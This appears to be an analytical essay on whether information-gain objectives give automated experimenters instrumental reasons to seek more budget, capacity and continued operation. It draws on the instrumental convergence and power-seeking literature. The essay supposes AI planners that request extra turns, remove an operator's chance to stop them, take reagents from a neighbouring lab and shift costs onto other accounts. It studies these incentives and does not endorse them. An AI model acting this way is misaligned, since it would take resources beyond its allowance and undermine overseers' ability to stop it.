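# Whether information-gain objectives give automated scientists instrumental incentives for resources and control

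## Automated experimenters and the argument that they would want more resources

An automated scientist is a computer system that chooses experiments, has robots or simulation software run them, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Many such systems calculate how much each available experiment would reduce, on average, their uncertainty about a stated question, then run the experiment with the highest figure. Statisticians call this figure expected information gain. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) describes it as the dominant criterion for adaptive experiments in many fields, particularly the behavioural sciences.

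In a separate literature on the risks of advanced AI, researchers argue that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stay switched on, because both help it achieve the goal. Experiments use up instrument time, reagents, computing and money, so the argument seems to apply to a machine scored on how much it learns. Whether it does depends on how the score adds up over time and on what the machine can do and predict. The question has some practical importance because researchers now propose building such goals into machines. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, Krenn and Champion (2026) call for a research programme to turn curiosity, surprise and interest into objectives a computer can calculate.

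### The experiment loop and its score

An automated scientist starts with a set of hypotheses and a probability for each. It chooses an experiment, uses the result to revise the probabilities, and then chooses another.

Suppose chemists give a pipetting robot eight compounds and tell it that exactly one of them blocks an enzyme. The robot can mix any selection of the compounds with the enzyme and read from a colour change whether the enzyme still works. Before the first test, each compound has a 1/8 probability of being the blocker. This starting distribution is the prior, and the distribution after a result is the posterior. Bayes's rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the observed result, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. If the robot mixes in four compounds and the enzyme stops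 working, those four rise to 1/4 each and the other four drop to zero. With a colour reader that errs one time in ten, the four would rise only to 0.225 each, and the others would keep 0.025 each.

Entropy measures how uncertain such a distribution is. For hypotheses $\theta$ with probabilities $p(\theta)$ it is

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta),$$

in bits. Eight equally likely compounds give 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single one out. Four give 2 bits, and certainty gives 0. The information gain from a result is the entropy before it minus the entropy after it, so the four-compound test yields 1 bit with a perfect reader and about 0.53 bits with the faulty one.

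The robot has to choose before it knows the result, so it averages over the results it might get. Take a test of one compound alone, with the perfect reader. One time in eight the enzyme stops and the robot learns all 3 bits at once. Seven times in eight nothing happens, seven candidates remain, and the gain is only 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, against a certain 1 bit for the test of four, and the robot should therefore test four. In general, for an experiment $\xi$ with possible results $y$,

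$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right].$$

The right-hand form compares how strongly a particular hypothesis predicted the result with the average across all the hypotheses. An experiment scores zero if every hypothesis predicts its outcome equally well. This quantity is the mutual information between the unknown and the result.

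A single result can have a negative gain. If a robot is 90% sure of one of two answers and an odd reading pushes it back to fifty-fifty, its uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to 1. The average gain over results is never negative. Some researchers prefer to score a single result by what Krenn and Champion call Bayesian surprise, the size of the shift from prior to posterior, whether uncertainty rises or falls. This measure is zero only when beliefs do not change. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that the average Bayesian surprise over results equals the expected information gain.

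The score dates from 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley used a measure of information from Claude Shannon's theory of communication to compare experiments. His paper, *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considers the case where the purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Present-day versions keep his idea but often narrow it. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026), for instance, counts only information gained about chosen target quantities, not about the other unknowns in the model. The robot above likewise earns bits for identifying the blocker but none for finding out how the blocking works.

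### Choosing one step ahead or several

One-step selection, also known as greedy or myopic design, applies this score only to the next experiment and ignores how that experiment affects what the system can learn afterwards. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) says the method is popular because it is simple to implement and works when the number of experiments isn't known in advance.

One-step selection can fail when one action prepares for another. Suppose the robot has the faulty reader and can spend a turn cleaning it, which removes the errors. Cleaning reveals nothing about the compounds, so it scores 0 bits against 0.53 for a test, and one-step selection never chooses it. Lookahead planning scores whole sequences of actions. With two turns left, two tests with the faulty reader yield 1.06 bits, while cleaning and one good test yield 1, so testing is still better. With three turns left,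 three faulty tests yield 1.59 bits, while cleaning and two good tests yield 2, so the robot should clean first. The objective's horizon is how far ahead it counts gains, and here extending it from two turns to three changes the best first move from testing to cleaning.

*BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design* (2019) expresses lookahead as a recursion. Let $D$ be the data so far, $k$ the number of turns left, and $u(y \mid x, D)$ the gain when experiment $x$ gives result $y$. The value of running $x$ now is then

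$$Q_k(x \mid D) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[u(y \mid x, D) + \max_{x'} Q_{k-1}\big(x' \mid D \cup \{(x,y)\}\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the one-step score. The second is the best the system can do with its remaining turns after seeing $y$. One-step selection omits this second term, which is why *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2021) finds it inferior, in general, to planning over the whole run. But the number of histories to consider grows exponentially with the horizon, so exact planning is feasible only for short runs. Practitioners instead look a few steps ahead or train a neural network in simulation before the first real experiment, as *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* does. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) likewise trains its network on the gain accumulated over a whole sequence.

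In the recursion, $x$ ranges over experiments, and $k$ counts down from a number the programmer set. No choice of $x$ increases $k$. A program of this kind may plan very well within its budget (the number of experiments, hours, money or compute it may use), but it cannot choose to ask for a bigger one.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The argument that machines would reach past such limits comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, "unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued that such a robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so by its own scoring it should act to prevent that, and that it should also acquire space, time,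 energy and matter because they help with nearly every goal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that such systems would seek information through trade, spying, break-ins or better sensors. The reasoning is simple, but it has always had opponents. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled audience members who stood up, red in the face, to dispute it.

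An agent has an instrumental reason to do something when doing it serves a further goal. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The intermediate goals he discussed were self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, improving technology and acquiring resources.

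Bostrom qualified the thesis in ways that apply directly to experimenters. His argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose goal extends into the future. He allowed that an agent without an easy way to get resources may not find them worth the effort. In a footnote, he considered an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the last, but if the agent gave up nothing to get resources and no other action would serve its goal better, it would keep checking and keep acquiring resources to do so.

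The robot with the faulty reader is in much the same position. No finite number of error-prone tests reduces its entropy to exactly zero, so another test always has some expected gain, however small.

An automated experimenter is also a purer case than the chess robot, because its score rewards information whether or not anybody uses it. Bostrom counted information among the things that agents value as a means. He noted that, on the standard account, a piece of information is worth the improvement it brings to the agent's decisions, so information that would change no decision is worth nothing. That account assumes that knowledge has no value for its own sake, which is not true under Lindley's score. A chess robot has reason to stop studying openings once further study would not change its play, but a robot scored on bits of information does not have that reason to stop.

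The convergence thesis was a way to predict what a machine would do when its goals are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this explicit by modelling an observer's ignorance as a utility function drawn at random. When an automated scientist optimizes a formula its engineers wrote, they know its objective. They can find out whether that objective favours a bigger budget without a claim about most goals, which the formal power-seeking theorems are meant to establish.

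### Five conditions for the incentive

A budget-changing action alters the system's budget, its capacity (how many experiments it can run at once or per day) or its chance of being stopped, and does not itself run an experiment. Let $V(b)$ be the highest total gain that a planner can expect from budget $b$. Suppose an action leaves it with budget $b'$ and carries a further cost $c$ in the objective. The planner does better by taking the action when

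$$V(b') - c > V(b).$$

For this inequality to give a system an instrumental incentive, five conditions must hold.

- Value: more experiments raise the score the system can attain.
- Access: some available action changes the budget, the capacity or the chance of being stopped.
- Model: the system represents that effect when it compares actions.
- Horizon: the objective counts the later gain.
- Price: no cost in the objective cancels the gain.

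In the example with eight compounds and the perfect reader, a robot with two turns left can run two tests and gain 2 of the 3 bits. If it can instead spend one turn on a request to the laboratory's scheduling software that grants two extra turns, it will have three turns after the request, enough to gain all 3 bits. A planner that meets the five conditions therefore sends the request.

The incentive disappears if any one of these conditions fails. Extra turns have no value if there are only four candidate compounds, because two tests already settle the question. The robot has no access to extra turns if the scheduler takes requests only from staff. If the robot's internal model treats the number of turns as fixed, requesting more appears to waste a turn, yielding 1 bit instead of 2. The request also yields 1 bit instead of 2 if the objective's horizon is only two turns; the plans tie over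 three turns, and the request comes out ahead only over four. Finally, if the objective deducts 0.6 bits for each extra turn granted, the request nets 1.8 bits, which is less than the robot would gain without it.

The chance of being stopped affects the sum in the same way. If there is a 50% chance that an operator ends the run after the first test, the two turns yield an expected 1.5 bits, and an action that removed that chance without using a turn would add half a bit.

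When all five conditions hold, the conclusion follows from the definition of "optimal". An optimal planner takes the plan with the highest expected score, and some plan that includes a budget-changing action scores higher than every plan without one. The comparison must include all the alternatives. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an encyclopedia entry on AI alignment, warns against arguments that show only that a strategy beats doing nothing. For example, a request for more turns may score higher than doing nothing but lower than an ordinary test.

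Few people dispute the inequality, but they disagree about which of its conditions real systems meet, most sharply about access and model. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that a chess program's goals have no meaning outside the search space of chess, so Omohundro's dangers cannot arise from algorithms of this type. This argument fits the recursion above exactly, because a program whose moves are experiments has no move called "persuade the operator". Omohundro took the opposite view in his March 2008 talk on the chess robot, which he posted as a transcript the following year. He held that a truly intelligent system will treat any barrier to a useful action as a problem to solve. The two positions are about different machines. If a system can only choose actions from a list that its programmers wrote, the list determines its access. If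 its actions are computer code or messages to people, nobody has written out everything those actions can bring about, and access depends on permissions and how well people guard them. Krenn and Champion expect people to go on deciding how artificial scientists' resources are allocated, but that depends on institutions, and nothing in the objective guarantees it.

The model condition is easier to meet now than when the argument first appeared. Arbital's entry points out that a program will not treat more computing power as useful unless it understands, in effect, that it is a program and would achieve more with more computing power. According to the entry, machine-learning algorithms in 2016 still lacked this understanding. A network trained in simulation to choose experiments still lacks it by construction, because its simulator includes only the effects the programmers put in. But Tarsney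 describes a newer type of system, the language agent, in which a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model draws up a plan, and software carries the plan out. Such a system's instructions can include its own time limit, and the system can reason about that limit in the same words it uses for the chemistry.

The value and horizon conditions are easier to settle, at least for a system with a written objective, because both follow from the formula. According to Arbital, a system's appetite for resources is unlimited if, for every plan, there is another that scores higher and uses one more joule of energy. If we replace the extra joule with an extra experiment, this condition holds for the robot with the faulty reader but fails after the third test for the robot with the perfect reader. One-step selection fails the horizon condition. A lookahead planner whose horizon equals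 its present budget also fails it, because the extra turns would come after its horizon.

Cost is the condition that theory most often leaves out. Ginebra (2007) observes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that statisticians usually choose experiments by maximizing a measure of information without considering costs. This is harmless as long as someone else controls the spending. An engineer who gives the same objective to a system that can also place orders has specified the value of experiments but not their cost. Arbital itself makes an exception to convergence for an agent whose goal needs only bounded effort and whose utility function penalizes its impact on the world. Such an agent would plausibly take only the minimum it needs, but someone has to build it that way.

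### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

The five conditions establish that an objective, together with a set of actions, favours a certain step, but a particular machine may not take it. According to Arbital, a claim about instrumental convergence describes a logical property of the space of possible agents and is not a prediction about any one laboratory. Bostrom objected to the word "drive" for a similar reason. He wrote that people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to fill in forms. An instrumental reason affects an agent's behaviour only if the agent sees that the step would help achieve its objective, and Bostrom cautioned that even then its behaviour may be hard to predict.

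A system's incentive to acquire resources may not match its behaviour. A planner that looks three steps ahead will miss a request for resources that helps only on the fourth, even though its objective would reward the request. Arbital describes how a system could come to seek resources without self-understanding. If programmers add computing power and the system starts to do better, training may reinforce whatever the system was doing at the time. An automated scientist that happened to ask for longer runs, got them, and scored well could acquire the habit of asking without representing why it works.

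Some researchers doubt that advanced systems need to be planners. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports the engineer Eric Drexler's view that research and development could become superhumanly capable as a collection of specialized tools, with no component that plans towards a goal. It also describes the opposing worry that a system of tools may acquire the properties of an agent even if none of its parts has them, and that users will want general capabilities badly enough to ask for them. An automated laboratory could remain a collection of tools or come to act as an agent. If one program scores experiments, another schedules the robots, and a person approves the purchases, no single component meets all five conditions.

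The objective itself is less clearly defined for language agents. A user who types "find out which compound blocks the enzyme" has not specified a formula, a time horizon or a penalty for using resources. The agent may behave like a planner with a long horizon, like a conscientious research assistant who stops when the time is up, or like neither, and this may vary between runs. Because there is no formal objective to analyse, the evidence has to come from what such agents do when they run into a limit.

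## How much extra experiments are worth under information gain and under discovery rate

When a system has a written objective, the value and horizon conditions depend on $V(b)$, the highest total gain a planner can expect from a budget of $b$ experiments. If $V(b)$ is still rising at the current budget, more experiments have value, and the slope determines how much a planner should give up to get them.

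### A larger budget never lowers the best expected total

Under information gain, $V(b)$ never falls as the number of experiments $b$ grows. A planner with $b+1$ experiments can carry out the best plan for $b$ and then run any other test. The expected gain from that last test is at least zero, so the longer plan scores at least as well. The system calculates these expectations from its own probabilities. If its model of the chemistry is wrong, it may learn more or less than $V(b)$, but its incentive still depends on what it expects to learn.

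The curve stops rising when no available experiment could separate the remaining hypotheses. For the robot with eight compounds and a perfect reader, $V(b)$ is 1, 2 and 3 bits for one, two and three tests, and stays at 3 bits after that. The curve can also level off below the starting entropy. If two of the eight compounds had arrived already mixed in one vial, no test could tell them apart. The blocker would have a one-in-four chance of being in that vial, and one bit would then stay unresolved, so the curve would level off at 2.75 bits.

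The curve can get steeper before it levels off. For the robot that can clean its faulty reader, the third and fourth turns are each worth almost twice as much as the first or second, because cleaning is worthwhile only when enough turns remain to use the clean reader. A planner with slightly too few turns to justify some preparation may therefore value an extra turn more than a planner with very few turns.

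### A request for more tests, worked through

Suppose a system has two equally likely hypotheses and a test that gives the wrong answer one time in ten. It starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After one test, it is 90% sure of one hypothesis, which leaves 0.469 bits, so the gain is 0.531 bits. Two tests agree 82% of the time, which leaves the system 98.8% sure, with 0.095 bits. They disagree the other 18% of the time, and the system returns to 1 bit. The average uncertainty after two tests is 0.258 bits, so the expected gain is 0.742 bits. The same calculation gives 0.862 bits for three tests, 0.922 for four and 0.957 for five.

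Now give the system two slots and let it spend one of them on a single request for two more, which succeeds with probability $p$. If it asks, it is sure of one test and will have three if the request succeeds, so it expects

$$0.531 + p\,(0.862 - 0.531) = 0.531 + 0.331\,p.$$

If it doesn't ask, it runs two tests and expects 0.742. Asking is better when the chance of success, $p$, exceeds $0.211/0.331$, or about 0.64. A lookahead planner that meets the other conditions will therefore make the request if its estimate of $p$ is above that threshold. One-step selection never makes the request, however high $p$ is, just as it never cleans the faulty reader.

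If every test were worth the same, giving up one slot for a chance of two would break even at $p = 0.5$. The real threshold is higher because the tests the system might gain are worth less on average than the one it gives up. The threshold barely changes as the question gets closer to being settled, because the value of the test given up and the value of the tests gained shrink together. It is 0.67 with three slots and 0.63 with four, even though with four a successful request yields only 0.095 bits more than a failed one. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not make a planner stop requesting slots, but a fixed penalty per request does. If the penalty were 0.1 bits and requests were certain to be granted, a planner with two slots would still make the request, since it would gain 0.120 bits before the penalty, but a planner with four slots would gain only 0.035 bits and would not.

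The value of a third test also depends on the results of the first two. It adds 0.120 bits on average, but only 0.03 if the first two agreed, compared with 0.531 if they disagreed. If asking for a third test carried a small penalty, a planner that could see the first two results before asking would ask only when they disagreed.

Many objectives discount later gains instead of cutting them off at a horizon, so each slot counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. The planner then does best to test first and make its request second. Even when it is certain the request will succeed, it asks only if that fraction is above about 0.71.

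Programmers can also set the horizon as the last time step at which information counts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, define the value of an information-seeking agent as the information it expects to receive up to a final time step $m$, which can depend on the current step. If $m$ is fixed at the last step of the present budget, extending the budget adds nothing to the score. If $m$ is always a hundred steps ahead of the current step, it eventually passes the end of any fixed budget, and information gained from an extension then counts.

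### How the total grows with the number of experiments

The shape of the curve over long runs depends on the kind of question. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby studied how much a stream of data reveals about future data. They found that as the stream gets longer, this amount can stay finite, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of the stream's length. For a model with finitely many parameters, it equals the information gained about those parameters, so their results apply to an experimenter trying to estimate them.

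When the set of hypotheses is finite, the total information gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior. This limit is low even for large sets, since a million equally likely hypotheses have just under 20 bits of entropy and doubling their number adds only one more. With a noisy instrument, the gains never quite reach zero, but they soon become small. In the two-hypothesis example, each test after the second adds roughly half as much as the one before.

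**Continuous quantities.** Many experiments measure numbers, such as reaction rates or binding strengths, and a number can always be known more precisely. Suppose a model has $d$ unknown numbers $\theta$ and its predictions vary smoothly with them. *Information-Theoretic Bayes Risk Lower Bounds for Realizable Models* (2021) gives a formula, which it credits to Clarke and Barron (1990), for the information that $n$ results carry about $\theta$. In bits,

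$$I_n \approx \frac{d}{2}\log_2\frac{n}{2\pi e} + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\log_2 |F(\theta)|\big] + h(\theta).$$

Here $h(\theta)$ is the entropy of the prior density, and $F(\theta)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the probabilities of a single result respond to small changes in the unknowns. Only the first term depends on $n$, and it grows by $d/2$ bits each time $n$ doubles.

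*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains where the logarithm comes from. After $n$ observations, the typical error in each estimated number is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With $d$ such numbers, the region of plausible values shrinks in proportion to $n^{-d/2}$, and the logarithm of that shrinkage is $(d/2)\log_2 n$ bits. In the simplest case, a system measures one number with bell-curve noise and starts with uncertainty as wide as the noise. It then gains exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+n)$ bits, so 3 measurements give 1 bit, 15 give 2, 63 give 3 and 255 give 4.

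This curve has no ceiling, so the value condition holds at every budget. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that total information gain over an infinite horizon may not converge unless the objective discounts later gains or the prior has finite entropy. But the curve becomes very flat. With $d$ unknowns, the next experiment after $n$ is worth about $0.72\,d/n$ bits, which is 0.007 bits for ten unknowns and a thousand completed experiments. Subtracting a fixed number of bits for each experiment therefore limits how many are worth running. If the objective subtracts 0.01 bits, a planner with ten unknowns has no use for more than about 720 experiments. Rounding also restores the ceiling, because a system that needs a binding strength only to three decimal places has a finite set of possible answers.

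Some agents in the theoretical literature explore for information only while the gain they expect exceeds a threshold. Leike and Hutter describe one such agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which mainly pursues reward and compares the threshold with the gain it expects within its horizon. The share of its steps spent exploring falls towards zero, but so does the threshold, so exploration gets rarer without necessarily ending.

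In the formula, experiments with better instruments raise the Fisher information, which lifts the whole curve without changing its slope. If every reading has Gaussian noise, halving the noise's standard deviation quadruples the Fisher information for each unknown, which adds as many bits as quadrupling the number of experiments. So a planner that values a longer run also values a better detector, and late in a run the detector may be much easier to get than that many extra experiments. Lookahead among ordinary experiments may matter less by then. For smooth models, *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) argues that one-step selection is as good as any strategy in the long run. That result only covers choosing among measurements, so it gives no reason to expect one-step selection to request a detector.

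*Rate-Distortion Bounds on Bayes Risk in Supervised Learning* (2016) states the logarithmic law only for smooth models. It counts the effective number of dimensions, so two constants that affect the results only through their product count as one. The results need not be independent. Bialek and colleagues expect the same growth for correlated data under fairly mild conditions, and *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) extends the derivation to dependent sequences. However, the number of results must be large, and in some problems it may have to be enormous.

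Bialek and colleagues give an example in which the unknown is the frequency of a ripple in a distribution. With little data, a frequency that is much too high nearly always fits best, because its crests happen to fall on the data points. More data hardly help until there are enough to rule out all the false fits. The estimate then moves quickly to the right value, which they compare to an "aha!" moment. An experimenter whose model predicted such a jump just beyond its budget would have an unusually strong reason to extend the run.

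**Open-ended questions.** A chemist who maps how a reaction's yield depends on temperature, without assuming an equation, can keep adding detail as data come in. *Thinking about the brain* describes such problems as having a number of parameters that effectively grows with the data, and finds that the total then grows as a power of $n$ less than one. If the power is one half, going from 100 to 10,000 experiments multiplies the total by ten, whereas $\log_2 n$ only doubles.

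Even here, the average gain per experiment falls towards zero. Bialek and colleagues prove this law of diminishing returns for any data stream whose statistics do not change over time. An automated scientist whose objective adds up bits over a list of unrelated questions might be able to avoid it by starting a new question whenever progress on the current one slows. For example, a laboratory with a thousand enzymes, each with its own eight candidate compounds and a perfect reader, can gain three bits from every three tests until it reaches 3,000 bits. The total rises in a straight line over that range, so the value of extra capacity does not decline.

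Information gain can also rise in a straight line with the number of experiments when the score covers unrelated facts. Suppose a million compounds are each equally likely to be active or inactive, and no pattern links them. A perfect test of one compound yields one bit about the list of answers but reveals nothing about any untested compound. Each of the million tests therefore adds equally to a score defined over the whole list, but none adds to a score for predicting the remaining compounds. Two engineers could both say that their systems maximize information without noticing that the systems have very different incentives to seek laboratory time.

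| Kind of question | Best expected total after $n$ experiments | Effect of doubling $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Finite set of hypotheses | Rises towards a ceiling no higher than the prior entropy | Little or nothing near the ceiling |
| $d$ continuous quantities | About $(d/2)\log_2 n$ plus a constant | Adds about $d/2$ bits |
| Open-ended, with some regularity | Grows as $n^a$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 | Multiplies the total by $2^a$ |
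| Long list of unrelated questions | Proportional to $n$ until the list runs out | Doubles the total |

All of these totals measure what results reveal about the hypotheses. Some theorists have also studied agents whose score rewards unpredictable results. Leike reports that an agent of this type works badly in noisy surroundings because the noise distracts it from telling hypotheses apart. In the two-hypothesis example, the test's 10% error rate adds 0.469 bits of unpredictability to every result, so under that score another test is always worth at least 0.469 bits, even when the question is almost settled.

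### Counting discoveries instead of bits

An experiment whose outcome is already certain yields no information, but it may still produce something useful. If a robot is certain that every alloy in a family forms metallic glass, making another one teaches it nothing, but its programmers may count each new glass as a discovery. The value condition can therefore still hold under a discovery count when there is no information left to gain.

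Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, studied this objective, which they call active search. The system searches a pool of items for targets. Each query reveals whether one item is a target, and the score is the number of targets found within a fixed number of queries. A more accurate model raises the score only if it helps the system find more targets. The last query can't inform any later choice, so the best policy is to use it on the item most likely to be a target.

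They illustrate the benefit of planning with three items. Two form a pair in which either both are targets or neither is, and the third is independent. The pair has a 0.3 chance of being targets, and the single item has a 0.4 chance. With one query, the system should query the single item, for an expected 0.4 targets. With two queries, one-step selection queries the single item and then one of the pair, for an expected 0.7 targets. A planner queries one of the pair first, then queries the other if the first is a target and the single item if it is not, for an expected 0.88. With three queries, the system can check every item and expects 1.0. With planning, the second query adds 0.48 expected targets, more than the first, because the planner can use the first result to choose what to query next.

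Garnett and colleagues proved that in some problems a policy that looks further ahead can beat a shorter-sighted one by any factor. But Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018) proved in *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* that no algorithm with a practical (polynomial) running time can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best expected count. A real machine therefore has to estimate what a larger budget is worth, which an ideal maximizer would know.

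Their own method estimates it with the simplifying assumption that, after each candidate query, the system will spend the rest of its budget in a single batch on whichever items then look most promising. They tested it on 118,678 known alloys, about 4% of which form metallic glass. With budgets of 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 queries, it found on average 94.5, 279, 466, 645 and 815 glasses. Increasing the budget ninefold, from 100 to 900, therefore produced 8.6 times the discoveries. For an information score on continuous quantities, the same increase adds only about 1.6 bits per unknown. The discovery curve had hardly begun to flatten at 900 queries, though it must eventually, since the pool contains just 4,746 glasses.

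The size of the budget also changed how the method searched. After 100 queries, the version with a budget of 900 had found 89.0 glasses, fewer than the 94.5 found by the version with a budget of 100, because it was still exploring. In a simulated search over points in a square, the method typically left many of the most likely targets until the end. A planner that does this loses more from being stopped early than one that tests the most likely targets first.

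Jiang and colleagues fix the number of queries, so their program cannot add more, however valuable they would be. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) also fixes the number, and uses imitation learning to reduce the computation needed to choose queries.

### Totals, rates and what they reward

"Discovery rate" can be defined in several ways, which create different incentives. The alloy results show how run length matters. Suppose a laboratory tests one alloy a day and compares a 100-day run with a 900-day run.

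If the score is total discoveries by day 900, the long run wins by 815 to 94.5. If the score is discoveries per calendar day over those 900 days, the long run wins by 0.91 to 0.11, because days when the system is off still count. These two scores create the same incentives, because dividing by a fixed number of days does not change which plan scores higher. Both reward operating until day 900 and give no reason to continue after it. A total with no end date would reward every extension that could produce another discovery.

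If the score is the average per day of operation, the short run scores higher, 0.945 to 0.906. A longer run raises the average only if the added days are better than the average so far. They usually aren't as a pool runs down, and then a system maximizing this score does best to stop early. But in the example with three items, the average is 0.40 after one query, 0.44 after two and 0.33 after three, so at one query a day the system does best to run for two days. Learning can therefore give a system scored on its average an incentive to run longer, up to a point.

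Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect of capacity, meaning how many tests can run at once. Modern drug-screening equipment can process 96 or more compounds together. On ten drug-discovery datasets, with a budget of 500 tests, their method found an average of 295 active compounds when it tested one at a time and 264 when it tested in batches of 100. Batching found fewer because the system had to choose all 100 compounds before seeing any of their results. If each round takes a day, the batches finish in 5 days instead of 500, so they yield about 53 discoveries per day instead of 0.6, but 0.53 per test instead of 0.59.

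A system scored per day therefore has a strong reason to seek parallel capacity, while one scored per test usually has a reason to avoid using it. One exception is that batches of five, with 301 active compounds found, did slightly better than single tests. Jiang and colleagues suspect that batching made their approximate method explore a little more. Optional extra capacity never hurts the best possible policy, because the planner can leave the extra slots empty, but under a per-test score the planner has nothing to gain from them.

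| Score | More capacity | A longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Total discoveries by a date | Rewarded | Rewarded up to the date |
| Discoveries per calendar day of a fixed period | Rewarded | Rewarded up to the end of the period |
| Average discoveries per day of operation | Rewarded | Rewarded only if the added days beat the average |
| Discoveries per experiment | Not rewarded | Rewarded only if the added experiments beat the average |

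Discoveries per experiment comes closest to rewarding neither, but it is a poor goal for a laboratory because a system could maximize it by testing the one item it is surest about and then stopping.

### Searching until a target is reached

A laboratory can avoid that problem by fixing the number of discoveries it needs and minimizing the cost of finding them. Jiang, Garnett and Moseley (2019) studied this version of active search in *Cost Effective Active Search* and found that the best policy is again hard to approximate. If the laboratory asks for 50 active compounds, a fifty-first has no value and testing for it adds cost, so a planner that has found 50 has reason to stop. Before then, it still has reason to avoid running out of budget. If the present budget may not be enough to find 50, an extension is valuable, but only insofar as it helps reach that target.

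An information goal can take the same form. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) begins with the problem of finding the true hypothesis at the lowest expected cost when tests never err. The robot with the perfect reader would run three tests and stop. If the reader makes errors, the robot can never be certain, so it has to be told what level of confidence is enough. In the two-hypothesis example, a system told to stop at 99% confidence stops once one answer has three more results in its favor than the other, which takes about 3.7 tests on average. It may need a fourth and fifth test, and occasionally several more, but it has no use for a thousand.

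A planner that minimizes cost still has one incentive, which is to make each test cheaper. Whether that is harmless depends on how the laboratory measures cost. The planner gains by using less if the measure covers everything a test consumes, but if it covers only what the laboratory charges to the system's own account, the planner gains just as much by moving the charge to someone else's.

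## What the power-seeking theorems say about an experimenter

Since 2016, several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals, or with any goal, do better by gathering resources and staying in operation. Their theorems are the most exact versions of the instrumental convergence thesis. Most of the theorems concern goals picked without regard to their content. A simpler argument, in which one laboratory imitates another, is more informative to an engineer who has already chosen an experimenter's goal.

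### Resources that an agent can leave unused

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled a world divided into regions. At each step the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and what it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. An action changes the region's state and may use up or produce resources. The agent's utility has one term for each region $i$, which depends only on that region's final state $s_i$:

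$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

The agent then picks the feasible plan with the highest final utility.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's first lemma concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent, because $U_i$ is the same whatever happens there. They define a "cheap lunch" as a course of action in that region that relies on spare resources without using them up and produces new resources. Solar panels are their example, since they take energy to make and later return it. If a plan takes nothing from the region, and a cheap lunch is possible with resources that the plan leaves unallocated, then the agent can add the cheap lunch and score just as well. It does strictly better if its best strategy needs the new resources. They conclude that such an agent will take resources unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to, and that it will trade for them only while trade is more profitable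 than force.

Total information gain fits this kind of utility function surprisingly well. If $H_t$ is the entropy after $t$ experiments, the intermediate terms cancel when the gains are added up:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{b} (H_{t-1} - H_t) = H_0 - H_b.$$

Therefore, unless the objective discounts later gains, the total depends only on the robot's final records. Let those records be one region and the neighboring research group's storeroom another. The objective has no term for the storeroom, so a plan that takes spare reagents from it scores at least as well as one that leaves them there.

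But the model leaves out uncertainty. Each region's present state and the agent's action determine the region's next state, and the agent knows both when it plans. It could predict every test result, so it would have nothing to learn. To cover an experimenter, the lemma would have to allow for chance outcomes, although the reasoning behind it would still hold.

### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, allowed for chance and asked what is best for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. Let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the most discounted reward the agent can expect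 when it starts from state $s$. They define the power of a state as

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

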